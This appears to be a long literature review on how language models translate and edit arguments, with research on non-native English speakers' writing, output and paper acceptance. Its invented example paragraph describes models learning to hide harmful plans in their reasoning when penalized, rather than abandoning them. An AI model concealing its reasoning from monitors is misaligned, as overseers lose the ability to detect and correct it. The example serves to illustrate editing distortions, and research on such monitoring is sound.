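Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 translate 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. An estimated 2.9% of the translations contained a major error, such as a reversed negation, the wrong agent or a mishandled doctrinal term. Another 9.3% contained a minor one. The passages averaged about 47 Pali words, so at that rate a long text would contain several major errors.

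These estimates come from a panel of three stronger language models, which could consult a human translation. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked 500 of the panel's verdicts. The panel found nearly all the errors that Metzger found, but about a third of the translations it marked as wrong were acceptable. The true error rates may therefore be lower. They should also be lower for English essays translated into a major modern language, because models are trained on far more text in both languages.

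Qin and Xing (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Large Language Models*, compared translations of classical Chinese philosophical terms by ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model, with the official translations. Research on terms covers a narrower problem than translating whole arguments, because a model could match every official term and still misplace a "not".

Modern academic prose is closer in style to an alignment essay. *Academic Discourse, Machine Translation and Quality Assessment* compared four systems on ten Italian and ten Spanish abstracts. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek made fewer serious errors than DeepL and Google Translate. Li et al. studied translations into English, which matter to authors who draft in their own language. Both human and ChatGPT translations conveyed less of the author's presence and attitude than original academic writing. The loss was greater in the human translations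 on several measures, while ChatGPT's differed from the originals mainly in how modest they sounded. Hiring a translator would therefore not necessarily prevent this loss. *Semantic degradation of scientific text in AI editing* found that it can also occur when a model edits an English draft.

The largest of these studies, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), used professional annotators to assess more than a million words of literary translation in seven language directions. Four models each translated the text and then revised the translation using different methods. Revision reliably improved fluency and style, but the gains in accuracy were smaller and varied between models. Asking a model to polish its translation of an essay could therefore make the remaining errors harder to notice.

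This finding probably carries over to philosophical prose, since it concerns what models change when they revise. Readers' preferences, such as the one reported in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), carry over less well, because readers may enjoy a novel less for reasons unrelated to accuracy. How well a translated argument reads is not a reliable sign of whether the translation is accurate.

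### Why back-translation can hide an error

Someone who can't read the target language can check a translation by having it translated back into the original language and comparing the result with the source text. Bible translation consultants usually assess accuracy this way, according to *User Study for Improving Tools for Bible Translation* (2023).

Back-translation works well for errors that survive the second translation, such as missing sentences and, usually, wrong numbers. But the second translation can also hide an error by undoing it. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on machinery manuals that reviews this research, mentions an early study in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. A system may translate an idiom word for word into nonsense, then translate the nonsense back into the original words. A strong language model can also restore the likely intended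 meaning of a faulty sentence.

Vague wording can also hide an error. The faulty German version of Yudkowsky's sentence might be translated back into English as "If someone builds a too-powerful AI, then as things stand all humans and all biological life on Earth will die shortly afterwards." A careful reader would notice that "I expect" is missing. However, "as things stand" looks like a good paraphrase of "under present conditions", because the English phrase can refer to circumstances as well as information. The back-translation also renders "Wenn" as "if", so the reader doesn't learn that it could have meant "when".

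The back-translation has to happen in a new session, because in the same chat the model still has the original in its context and may copy it.

User studies of back-translation have had mixed results. In an experiment in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022), back-translations increased people's trust in the system but didn't help them identify or improve poor translations. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), English speakers decided whether Spanish translations were good enough to share. Some saw highlighted errors, an explanation from a language model, a back-translation or a table of questions and answers. According to *INVAR-Agri*, back-translation improved their decisions the most and caused the least over-reliance. *INVAR-Agri* also cites a study in which back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an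 automatic quality score did. However, medical instructions contain concrete details such as doses, which are rare in abstract arguments.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, are more optimistic about back-translation. They expect that a good back-translation system will rarely hide an error and will at worst add new ones, which would make users too cautious. In their method, a language model writes questions about the original sentence, then answers them separately from the original and the back-translation. Different answers suggest a translation error. On COVID-19 texts with planted errors, the answers matched least when the error changed the meaning of a phrase.

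A reader can use this method with questions that test the reasoning. For Yudkowsky's sentence, one could ask whether building a too-powerful AI would still be fatal under different conditions. Ki and colleagues count a change from "small" to "very small" as a minor error, but two alignment researchers may disagree about that very difference.

### Other ways to check a translation

Metzger compared several checks that rank translations by risk without needing a human translation, so that a reviewer can start with the most suspicious. In a sample that overrepresented high-risk passages, the 20% that back-translation ranked as riskiest contained 67.1% of the major errors. When three models stronger than the translators scored each translation directly against the Pali, the riskiest 20% contained 94.7% of the major errors. With models about as strong as the translators, the figure was 79.2%.

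The figure for the stronger models is probably too high, because the same three models were also used to determine what counted as a major error. Among the 500 translations that Metzger labelled personally, many of them chosen because they were difficult, the 20% that the models rated riskiest contained 73.6% of the major errors. A stronger model still seems to be the best automatic check, but readers who already translate with one of the best models may have nothing stronger to check it with.

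A reader can also compare two independent translations and check the original where their meanings differ, for example where one has "falls" ("if") and the other "sobald" ("as soon as"). In Metzger's study, the 20% of translations that differed most from those of the other two models contained an estimated 40.9% of all major errors, about twice what a random 20% would contain. This estimate covers the whole collection and isn't directly comparable with the figures above. The comparison can miss errors that both models make, and it can flag harmless differences between good translations.

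Asking for translations with different purposes may help. Kurowsky's *Übersetzen von Latein und Altgriechisch mit ChatGPT* compares versions that stay close to the Latin or Greek with fluent ones for general readers. For an alignment essay, a reader could read the fluent version and check the close one wherever the argument depends on a condition or a hedge.

A term list also helps with everyday words that have a special meaning. *Towards Global AI Inclusivity* (2024) describes a multilingual list of AI terms from papers at leading conferences and concludes that GPT-4o, now an old model, did not translate them precisely enough. Forum expressions such as "sharp left turn" may be missing from such a list, so readers would have to add them. They could also add "would", "likely" and "only if", which glossaries usually leave out.

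Reading the translation beside the original is the safest check for anyone with some English. Most of the dangerous changes in meaning involve a few dozen common words, including "if", "unless", "not", "every", "may" and "would", so even a beginner who can't follow every sentence can find these words in the English and look for their counterparts in the translation. Authors who translate their own drafts into English can do the same in reverse, and because they know what they meant, they can also check whether each step still follows from the one before. These checks don't help much with sarcasm, so asking someone who knows the forum is probably quicker there.

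## What language model editing does to a text

An author who drafts in English needs less from a language model than one who needs a translation, because most of the right words are already in the draft. The model may replace them anyway. How much of the meaning is kept depends partly on what the author asks for and partly on whether the author notices the changes.

### One paragraph, corrected and redrafted

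The left column of this table is an invented draft about whether people can catch a dishonest model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The other columns show how correcting and redrafting might change each sentence.

| Draft | Corrected | Redrafted |
|---|---|---|
| Many researchers hope to catch dishonest model by reading the reasoning it writes before the answer. | Many researchers hope to catch a dishonest model by reading the reasoning it writes before the answer. | Now last: "Monitoring a model's reasoning is therefore not a reliable safeguard against deception." |
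| I am not sure that this will work for long time. | I am not sure that this will work for a long time. | Merged with the sentence above |
| If developers punish the model every time it writes a bad plan, it maybe learns to hide the plan instead of give up it. | If developers punish the model every time it writes a bad plan, it may learn to hide the plan instead of giving it up. | Now second: "Penalizing harmful plans teaches models to conceal them rather than abandon them," |
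| In our small experiment this happened in two from five runs. | In our small experiment this happened in two out of five runs. | End of the second sentence: "as our experiments demonstrate." |
| So I would not train on the reasoning, at least until we understand better when the hiding starts. | So I would not train on the reasoning, at least until we understand better when the hiding starts. | Now first: "Developers should never train on a model's reasoning." |

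Correcting adds two articles and fixes a preposition and a verb phrase. It also changes "maybe learns" to "may learn", which rewords the hedge without changing its strength. The last sentence has no errors, so it stays the same.

The redraft reads better, and many readers will like having the recommendation first. Some of the new vocabulary is harmless, such as "conceal" for "hide". Changing "bad" to "harmful" is probably right, but it is a guess, since a "bad plan" could also be an incompetent one. But the redraft also changes "may learn" to "teaches", and it turns two runs out of five in one small experiment into "our experiments demonstrate". It replaces the author's personal and temporary advice with a rule for all developers that uses the word "never".

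The worst change is in the last sentence, and a grammar check would not catch it. The author thinks that reading a model's reasoning could stop working if developers punish what they find there, so the author wants them to leave the reasoning alone. In the redraft, monitoring is unreliable in general, so the reader has no obvious reason to protect it.

### Starting from the author's own language

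Authors often have more exact words in their first language, which is a good reason to draft in it. A Spanish speaker, for example, can write "un plan dañino" (a harmful plan) and avoid the vague "bad". However, the sentence might continue "el modelo puede aprender a ocultarlo", where "puede" can mean either "can" or "may". The language model translating it has to choose between "the model can learn to hide it", which describes an ability, and "the model may learn to hide it", which describes a risk, and both sound natural.

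An author who reads English better than they write it will probably notice "never" or "demonstrate", whether the text is a redraft or a translation. "Can" is easier to miss. An author who reads English less well and looks up "can" and "may" in a Spanish dictionary will find "poder" for both, so the dictionary won't show the difference. They need a colleague who knows both languages, or at least the checks for translated arguments described earlier, such as comparing two independent translations.

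### Requests for grammar fixes that change more than grammar

A correction as neat as the one in the table is hard to get. Researchers who build grammar correction systems call changes to already correct text over-correction. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models are good at making text more fluent but struggle to keep their edits minimal. According to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), a model given a plain request to correct grammar routinely makes changes that are a matter of taste along with the necessary fixes.

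Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku, told to edit the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and changed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

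The models in the main comparison also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have prompted some changes in content. Abdulhai and colleagues measured shifts in meaning by converting each essay into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. That method also responds to changes in vocabulary, so it can't show how many arguments changed. The self-driving car sentence is better evidence that a grammar edit can reverse a claim, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

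*Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026) compared edits by GPT-4o, the grammar checker Grammarly and a professional copyeditor on eight paragraphs from draft papers by two Ugandan researchers who are non-native English speakers. GPT-4o made 83 changes for readability, of which the study team judged 51 to be improvements, 20 neutral and 12 harmful. The copyeditor made 21, of which 19 were improvements. GPT-4o also removed ten pieces of key information, including citations.

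The copyeditor flagged seven unclear passages. GPT-4o flagged none, although it was prompted to point out unclear text instead of revising it. This matters more than the number of bad edits, because rewriting an unclear sentence can produce a clear one that doesn't mean what the author intended. The sample is tiny, and the copyeditor works for a training programme that some of the researchers are affiliated with, so the gap in quality may be smaller than it appears. GPT-4o is also an old model.

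### Confidence can rise or fall

In the table, redrafting makes the author sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested how often this happens by asking five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. Another model then judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. The stated certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model. Across two tasks, paraphrasing the findings and rewriting them as news, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

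The judge's verdicts matched the average opinion of human annotators better than a typical annotator's did. But the annotators agreed only weakly with each other, so many of the shifts must be slight. Most of the five models were also small. Belem and colleagues tried larger versions only on news rewriting and medical text, where the problem persisted and size did not consistently reduce it.

Telling the models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported cut the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% on average. The remaining changes were split about equally between increases and decreases. An author who adds such an instruction should therefore still check every hedge for added or lost certainty.

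Machine learning abstracts have changed in a way that fits this pattern. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. *SciZoom* treats this as a sign that models remove cautious wording, since a change in research norms should have made assertive words more common too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because authors could have become less cautious without using "demonstrate" more often, and nobody knows which of the abstracts a model had edited.

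Hedge counts can also stay the same while a text changes in other ways. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, had four older models polish 106 essays by Chinese university students with upper-intermediate English. Gemini 1.5 halved the number of hedges, GPT-4o left it almost unchanged and DeepSeek V3.2 raised it slightly. All four removed most of the words that address or include the reader, such as "we" and "you", which fell from 17.2 per 1,000 words to between 1.9 and 4.6. Liu and Zhu had prompted the models for "elite American/British academic discourse", so the models were partly following instructions. An author who uses that kind of prompt on a LessWrong post will probably lose the conversational tone that many readers there expect.

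The opposite problem, weakened claims, appears when authors ask a model to prepare their text for reviewers. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When they asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. In the invented paragraph, such an edit might add that "five runs do not establish that models conceal their plans."

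Some of this caution is justified. GPT-6 Astra edited texts to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and two PhD students compared its edits with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Both considered 13 of these warranted and only one unnecessary. The qualifications that GPT-6 Astra and two other models added were less useful. Both students judged 36 of 60 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. Four other PhD students found GPT-6 Astra's versions harder to read than versions that had only been polished, and thought the authors sounded less certain in them.

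The wording of the request made a large difference. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added unsupported qualifications. When they asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, most of those qualifications returned, even with no mention of reviewers. These measures count only claims that became weaker, so polishing could still have made other claims stronger, as the work of Belem and colleagues suggests.

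### What non-native authors gain, and what they report losing

The first reason authors give for using these tools is cost. August and colleagues cite a survey in which 59% of early-career Colombian researchers had paid for editing, although a premium edit cost nearly half their average salary. A chatbot costs little or nothing and is available at any hour. It also spares authors some embarrassment. One respondent in *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a large survey of researchers, had received several negative reviewer comments for not writing like a native speaker and could now improve the writing with a model's help.

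The relief can be emotional as well. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a LessWrong thread, a user with a good score on the TOEFL English test compares posting there to having thousands of examiners silently grade every word. The user comes up with the ideas, writes the draft and then has a model check grammar and phrasing, which seems a reasonable division of labour.

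Evidence on time saved is weaker. August and colleagues' copyeditor spent about four hours on each full paper, while GPT-4o returned its edits almost at once. But the researchers needed roughly half an hour to produce a document showing the changes to four paragraphs of a paper, and the author would still have to review them. The four hours were also the copyeditor's time, not the author's. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), students with more access to a model spent longer on their essays on average. Each group had only eight students, and they were not writing research papers, so this is only a reason to doubt that models save authors time.

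Loss of voice seems to depend on how much text the model supplies. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on money and happiness, and 55 of them could use a model. Those who relied on it heavily felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, but were about as satisfied with them. People who mainly looked things up or asked for advice reported no such loss. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the two kinds of user may have differed from the start. All participants were native English speakers, whereas a non-native author may feel that a fluent redraft is closer to their real voice than their original broken English.

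In *Negotiating identity in the age of ChatGPT*, Hu, Zhou and Hashim studied non-native researchers and urge them to reflect on how these tools affect their scholarly voice. Taubenheim calls AI "a relief and a risk" in her own writing and keeps asking herself which parts of a text are still hers.

Authors' trust in the model may be a bigger problem than its effect on their voice. The LessWrong user reads English comfortably, but when a model changes a sentence and the meaning looks accurate, the user's reaction is "I must be wrong, it must be right." Good reading skills don't help an author who has already decided that the model is right. Deferring to the model on articles and prepositions makes sense because it usually handles them better than the author does, but its only information about the five runs is what the author typed.

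If the author submits the redraft in the table unchanged, a reviewer may ask which experiments demonstrate the effect. The author has only one experiment, in which the effect was absent more often than present, and would have to defend or withdraw a claim they never meant to make. On a forum, this would happen in a public comment thread, and the author might need the model again to reply. LessWrong has a related objection to model-written posts, because it treats a post as testimony of what its author believes and can defend.

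### Ways to keep control of the wording

The simplest precaution is for the author to ask the model only to point out grammatical errors, and then fix them by hand. For the invented draft, a useful request would be: "List the grammatical errors, quote the words concerned and explain each correction. Do not rewrite the paragraph." Typing "may learn" forces the author to look at the phrase, and the explanation may prevent the same mistake next time. Nobody seems to have measured how many unwanted changes this method catches, and it gets tedious in a forty-page post.

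Authors who want their text edited rather than rewritten can ask the model for fewer changes. A professional editor in the LessWrong thread recommends requesting only typo fixes, because models' attempts to improve clarity tend to spoil the tone. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites research in which changing only the prompt's wording switched GPT models between minimal edits and rewriting for fluency. Authors can also adapt the method in *Edit-level Majority Voting*, which has one model correct the same text several times and keeps only the edits that recur. Three new chats are enough to do this. It should remove the model's one-off mistakes but not the changes it makes habitually. Switching models may not remove those either, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that different models push essays in much the same direction.

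It is better to ask a model for help with language and substance in separate requests. Given the results of Liao and colleagues, an author who wants to know what a reviewer might attack should ask for a list of objections, decide which are fair, and revise the claims personally before asking for polishing. Asking the model to fix the English and make the argument stronger in the same request can lead it to change how strong the claims are.

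Whatever edit the author requests, they should compare the result with the draft in a word processor, which can mark every difference. August and colleagues did this because GPT-4o did not show its changes. Taubenheim recommends keeping the first draft and a record of all AI assistance, which also helps if someone later questions who wrote the text. *llm acceptable use policy*, on the website of the writer Gwern, sets a stricter standard, under which authors should make sure that each edit is an improvement and then improve on it.

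Before editing, someone whose English is too weak for that comparison can write down in their own language what each sentence claims, how sure they are and what evidence they have. For the invented paragraph, the notes would include "one small experiment", "two of five runs" and "only if developers punish the reasoning". A bilingual colleague can then check those few items against the edited English in several minutes, which is much less work than editing the whole paper.

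## Whether non-native English speakers have gained in output and acceptance

If language models save non-native English speakers time, these authors may be able to write more papers, and better English could get more of those papers accepted. To test this, researchers need to know who uses the models. Authors often don't disclose their use, so most studies estimate it from changes in vocabulary.

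### Estimating use from word counts

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted how many of 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, contained each word. They predicted each word's 2024 frequency from its trend before ChatGPT. The 2024 draft, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, gives the formula as the word's 2022 frequency plus twice its rise from 2021 to 2022. A word found in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022 should reach 13% in 2024, and anything above that is excess. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted.

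New topics also bring new words, as the pandemic did with "coronavirus", so Kobak and colleagues sorted the excess words by hand into subject words and style words. Almost all the excess words of 2024 were style words, such as "crucial" and "notably". The 379 style words they found now serve as markers of language model use.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, illustrate the calculation with the word "these". In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their collection contained the word, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. If language models caused the whole 17-point excess, they must have edited at least 17% of the abstracts.

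The true number must be higher, because models also edit abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Suppose models edited 25 of the 100 abstracts and put "these" in every one. About eight of the 25 would have contained the word without any help, so the editing would add only 17. Models that use "these" less consistently would have to edit more than 25 abstracts to produce the same excess. The lower bound is therefore

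(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%.

This assumes that authors who use models would otherwise have used the word as often as everyone else.

Any single marker word is still absent from most edited texts. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a large set of markers, and chose the set that gave the highest reliable bound. For December 2025, they estimate that authors used a model on 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. A paper counts even if the model edited only part of it, so the 89% doesn't mean models wrote most of the text. Kobak and colleagues used the simpler subtraction, which gave 17 in the example, and found a minimum of 13.5% of abstracts for 2024. The newer method gives 31% for that year.

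None of this shows which papers a model edited. Of the 50 abstracts that contain "these", 33 would have contained it anyway, and the word alone can't distinguish them from the other 17. Holzwarth and colleagues report that software for detecting model use in individual papers has repeatedly proved inaccurate.

The estimates also become less certain over time because they assume that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend. People may adopt words from language models in their own writing, or avoid words that have come to look suspicious. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes earlier research in which some words associated with ChatGPT became less common as authors adapted. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which studies papers from a human-computer interaction conference, argues that fixed word lists track topics and fashions as closely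 as style. Sorting the words by hand removes most of the effect of topics, but the effect of fashions remains.

### Use by country

Holzwarth and colleagues applied their method to almost 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and grouped them by the country of the first author's institution. The table shows some of their results, and its first two columns of figures give the share of papers with at least one of a fixed set of 251 marker words.

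| Country of first author | With a marker word, 2022 | With a marker word, 2025 | Estimated model use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| India | 86% | 96% | 69% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |
| All countries with mostly native speakers | 92% | 96% | 37% |
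| All other countries | 79% | 95% | 72% |

Authors in countries where most people are not native speakers seem to use language models about twice as often as authors elsewhere. The figure for the United Kingdom is rough, with a standard error of seven percentage points, because 91% of British papers already contained a marker word in 2022, which left few papers where a change could show. Weak English can't be the only reason for using a model, because Japanese papers contained fewer marker words than Chinese ones before ChatGPT, yet estimated use is much lower in Japan than in China.

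Part of the difference between countries may come from how people edit. Kobak and colleagues point out that native and non-native speakers might use models equally often, with native speakers better at noticing and deleting unnatural words. The method would then miss many native speakers who use models.

The vocabulary gap has almost closed. In 2022, the share of papers with a marker word was 13 percentage points lower outside the mostly native English-speaking countries, and by 2025 the difference was one point. Holzwarth and colleagues call this "strong linguistic convergence". It is a limited kind of levelling, because a paper can do very well without marker words such as "invaluable".

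*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses data closer to AI safety research because it includes computer science papers. The study covered 1,121,912 papers posted on arXiv and the biology server bioRxiv or published in Nature journals between January 2020 and September 2024. The researchers compared word frequencies in human-written scientific text and a model's versions of such text, then estimated which mixture of the two best matched each month's papers. When they tested the method on mixtures with known proportions, the estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

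By September 2024, language models had substantially changed an estimated 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. These are shares of sentences, so they aren't comparable with the shares of papers above. They also exclude basic grammar and spelling corrections, so an author who used a model only for those should not count. Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*, a news summary of the study, reports more frequent use in countries with fewer English speakers.

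Estimates of language model use depend on the sample of model output used for comparison. For computer science abstracts on arXiv in early 2024, Liang and colleagues' method gave 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues note that another team got 35% with the same general approach but different prompts. Comparisons between groups within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, applied Liang's method to more than two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones. After adjustment for other differences, the average increase was two percentage points larger in the non-English-speaking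 group. These are again shares of sentences, so the contrast can't be compared directly with the one in the table. The pattern is clearer between individual countries. Papers from countries with lower average English proficiency tended to gain more AI-generated text, with increases ranging from 3.5 points in the Netherlands to 10.2 in China.

Among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a paper, the increase was also larger for those with fewer publications and citations. That is encouraging for newcomers to alignment research, but frequent use doesn't prove that it helps.

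### Papers per author

The best evidence on output is in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities. They counted an author as an adopter from the month when one of the author's abstracts first showed clear statistical signs of a language model. They compared each adopter's output before and after that month with that of similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs.

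Researchers who adopted language models posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than the comparison would predict. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated from names and institutions who was likely to be a native speaker. Output rose by 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN for adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions. For those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it rose by between 23.7% (arXiv) and 46.2% (SSRN).

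All groups gained on average, and the authors more likely to be non-native speakers gained more. For example, a researcher at an Asian university might have posted eight arXiv papers in the time that a colleague at an American one posted ten. If both adopt a language model and gain the average for their group, they will post about 11.4 and 12.4 in the same time. The first researcher's output would rise from 80% of the second's to about 92%, and the absolute gap would shrink from two papers to one.

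It is less clear that language explains the difference. Authors with Asian names who worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia gained about as much as those in Asia, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant only on bioRxiv. Many of them may have moved abroad as adults and still write in a second language, but others grew up speaking English, and language doesn't explain their gains.

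Timing is also a problem, because authors count as adopters only once they post a paper with signs of a language model. Someone in a productive period posts more papers, so their first with such signs is likely to fall in that period, and the model then gets credit for productivity that began without it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not identified a causal effect. They also can't tell which co-author used the model, and heavy editing can hide the signs. Native speakers who delete the words typical of a model would end up in the comparison group, so the estimated gains for native adopters could be wrong in either direction.

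Kusumegi and colleagues left the core AI subfields out of their output analysis, because the rapid growth of AI research could otherwise have looked like an effect of the tools. That was sensible, but it is the most important limit on applying their figures to alignment research, because those subfields are the closest to it.

Liu and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in biomedicine. Authors whose papers gained more AI-generated text tended to publish slightly more, and the link was stronger in non-English-speaking countries. The gap in output between English-speaking and non-English-speaking countries was widest among authors whose AI use had barely grown, and it narrowed as use increased. If the tools are responsible, they reduce the gap modestly and only for authors who use them.

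More papers don't necessarily mean more research, either. An author who splits one project into two preprints doubles their output without discovering anything new.

### Richer vocabulary is a poor measure of equality

Two studies claim that language models have reduced inequality in the writing itself. In *ChatGPT as Linguistic Equalizer?*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared about 2.5 million articles whose authors all had Chinese names and worked in China with several hundred thousand whose authors all had English names and worked in the United States or the United Kingdom. They scored each abstract for lexical diversity, which is higher when a text repeats fewer words. Between 2020–2023 and 2024, scores rose by 0.05 to 0.08 points more in the Chinese group than in the English-named group, and Lin and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT reduces linguistic disparities.

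Their data don't support that conclusion. The Chinese abstracts already had the more diverse vocabulary before 2024, so the increase widened their lead rather than closing a gap. The increase is also tiny compared with the average score, which was about 14.5 in both groups. The figures on relative rank are inconsistent too. Lin and colleagues report a steady lead of five percentiles before 2024 and a lead of 15.4 in 2024, but they describe the increase since 2023 as only 3.1 percentiles, with little change in the English-named group.

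The effect was larger in preprints, at 0.38 points in the simplest comparison and 0.17 when Lin and colleagues controlled for the author. This suggests that the Chinese authors changed how they wrote. A more recent version of the study covers more measures and finds more complex vocabulary and simpler sentence structure. It also reports that non-native authors whose vocabulary became more complex improved their yearly output relative to native authors. That association is more relevant to equality than the vocabulary score but, like the other output studies, does not establish cause and effect.

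*Bridging Language Barriers* (2025), a discussion paper from the labour economics institute IZA, examines over a million arXiv abstracts and finds that the lexical diversity of native and non-native authors converged after ChatGPT. This conflicts with the widening lead in Lin and colleagues' data. The samples differ, since arXiv covers fewer subjects and the non-native group there extends well beyond authors in China. Both results describe the wording of abstracts. A paper can score well for lexical diversity and still have plenty of the missing articles and unclear sentences that would have bothered a reviewer who used to reject papers for bad English.

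### Review scores and acceptance

Acceptance is a harder test than output because it depends on other people's judgement. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of abstracts by word and sentence length, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had been published in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers that showed such signs.

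Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in the review scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Among papers with signs of model use, those with the most elaborate prose scored worse, but this doesn't mean that using a model lowers a paper's score. Authors with weak results may have let the model write more of the text, in which case the elaborate prose is a symptom of a weak paper. Still, non-native authors have little reason to ask for more sophisticated English. Kusumegi and colleagues also fear that reviewers who can no longer rely on the writing to judge a paper will pay more attention to the author's reputation and institution.

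English may never have made much difference to acceptance at ICLR. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) looked at submissions from 2017 to 2023, all written before ChatGPT, and found that easier text and slightly longer sentences helped a little, but that the effects were weak overall. This doesn't fit well with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that complex writing did better among papers that showed no signs of language model use, but the two studies used different years and measures. If the effects were that weak, few papers were losing points for their English, so better English can't have raised many scores. In the survey by Amano and colleagues, by contrast, more than a third of the non-native ecologists reported a rejection because of their English. ICLR may be more tolerant than ecology journals. The ICLR data also leave out people who gave up before submitting, who may have had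 the most to gain.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) describes an experiment with 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Six language models reviewed versions of the papers that differed only in writing style, which was native or non-native in one comparison and confident or hesitant in the other. None of the models showed a significant preference for native or non-native style, whether the original paper had been accepted or rejected. All six preferred the confident versions, significantly so in 11 of 12 comparisons.

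These reviewers were language models, and people may react differently to grammatical errors such as a missing "the". For the original papers, scores from three of the models agreed with human scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. This makes the result more useful, but reviewers who agree about a paper's overall quality can still differ in how much awkward English annoys them. If human reviewers also reward confidence, an author could gain more from deleting "may" than from fixing the grammar. That would be a bad incentive in safety research, where "may" is often the correct word.

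*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) uses real reviews. Among papers accepted at ICLR 2024, ratings did not differ significantly between those classified as LLM-aided and the others after adjustment for research area. But only 1.1% of the 8,706 paper-review pairs involved an LLM-aided paper. Model use was common enough in computer science by then that the classifier must have counted most lightly edited papers as human-written. The comparison also can't show whether LLM use affected acceptance, because it includes only accepted papers.

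These ICLR results don't show whether the gap in acceptance between native and non-native English speakers has narrowed. Measuring that would require acceptance rates for both groups from before and after 2023, but the studies compare texts, not groups of authors. They suggest that polishing has at most a small effect on scores.

The evidence on citations has a similar gap, since it does not show whose papers gained them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited books 11.9% more often and chose slightly newer and less-cited work. They also studied 246 million visits to arXiv papers and found that, after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, people arriving from Bing opened less-cited papers than those arriving from Google. This could help unknown authors anywhere, including non-native speakers, find readers.

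### Other explanations for the gains

Growth in Chinese machine learning research can raise China's share of accepted papers even if language tools have no effect. Suppose a conference receives 4,000 submissions, 1,000 of them from China, and accepts 25% of the papers from China and 25% of the rest. Chinese papers then make up 25% of the programme. If submissions from China double and nothing else changes, their share rises to 40%, although a Chinese author's chance of acceptance is still 25%. A rising share can therefore be evidence that language tools help only if the acceptance rate rises too, and even a higher rate could be due to better funding or more experienced research groups.

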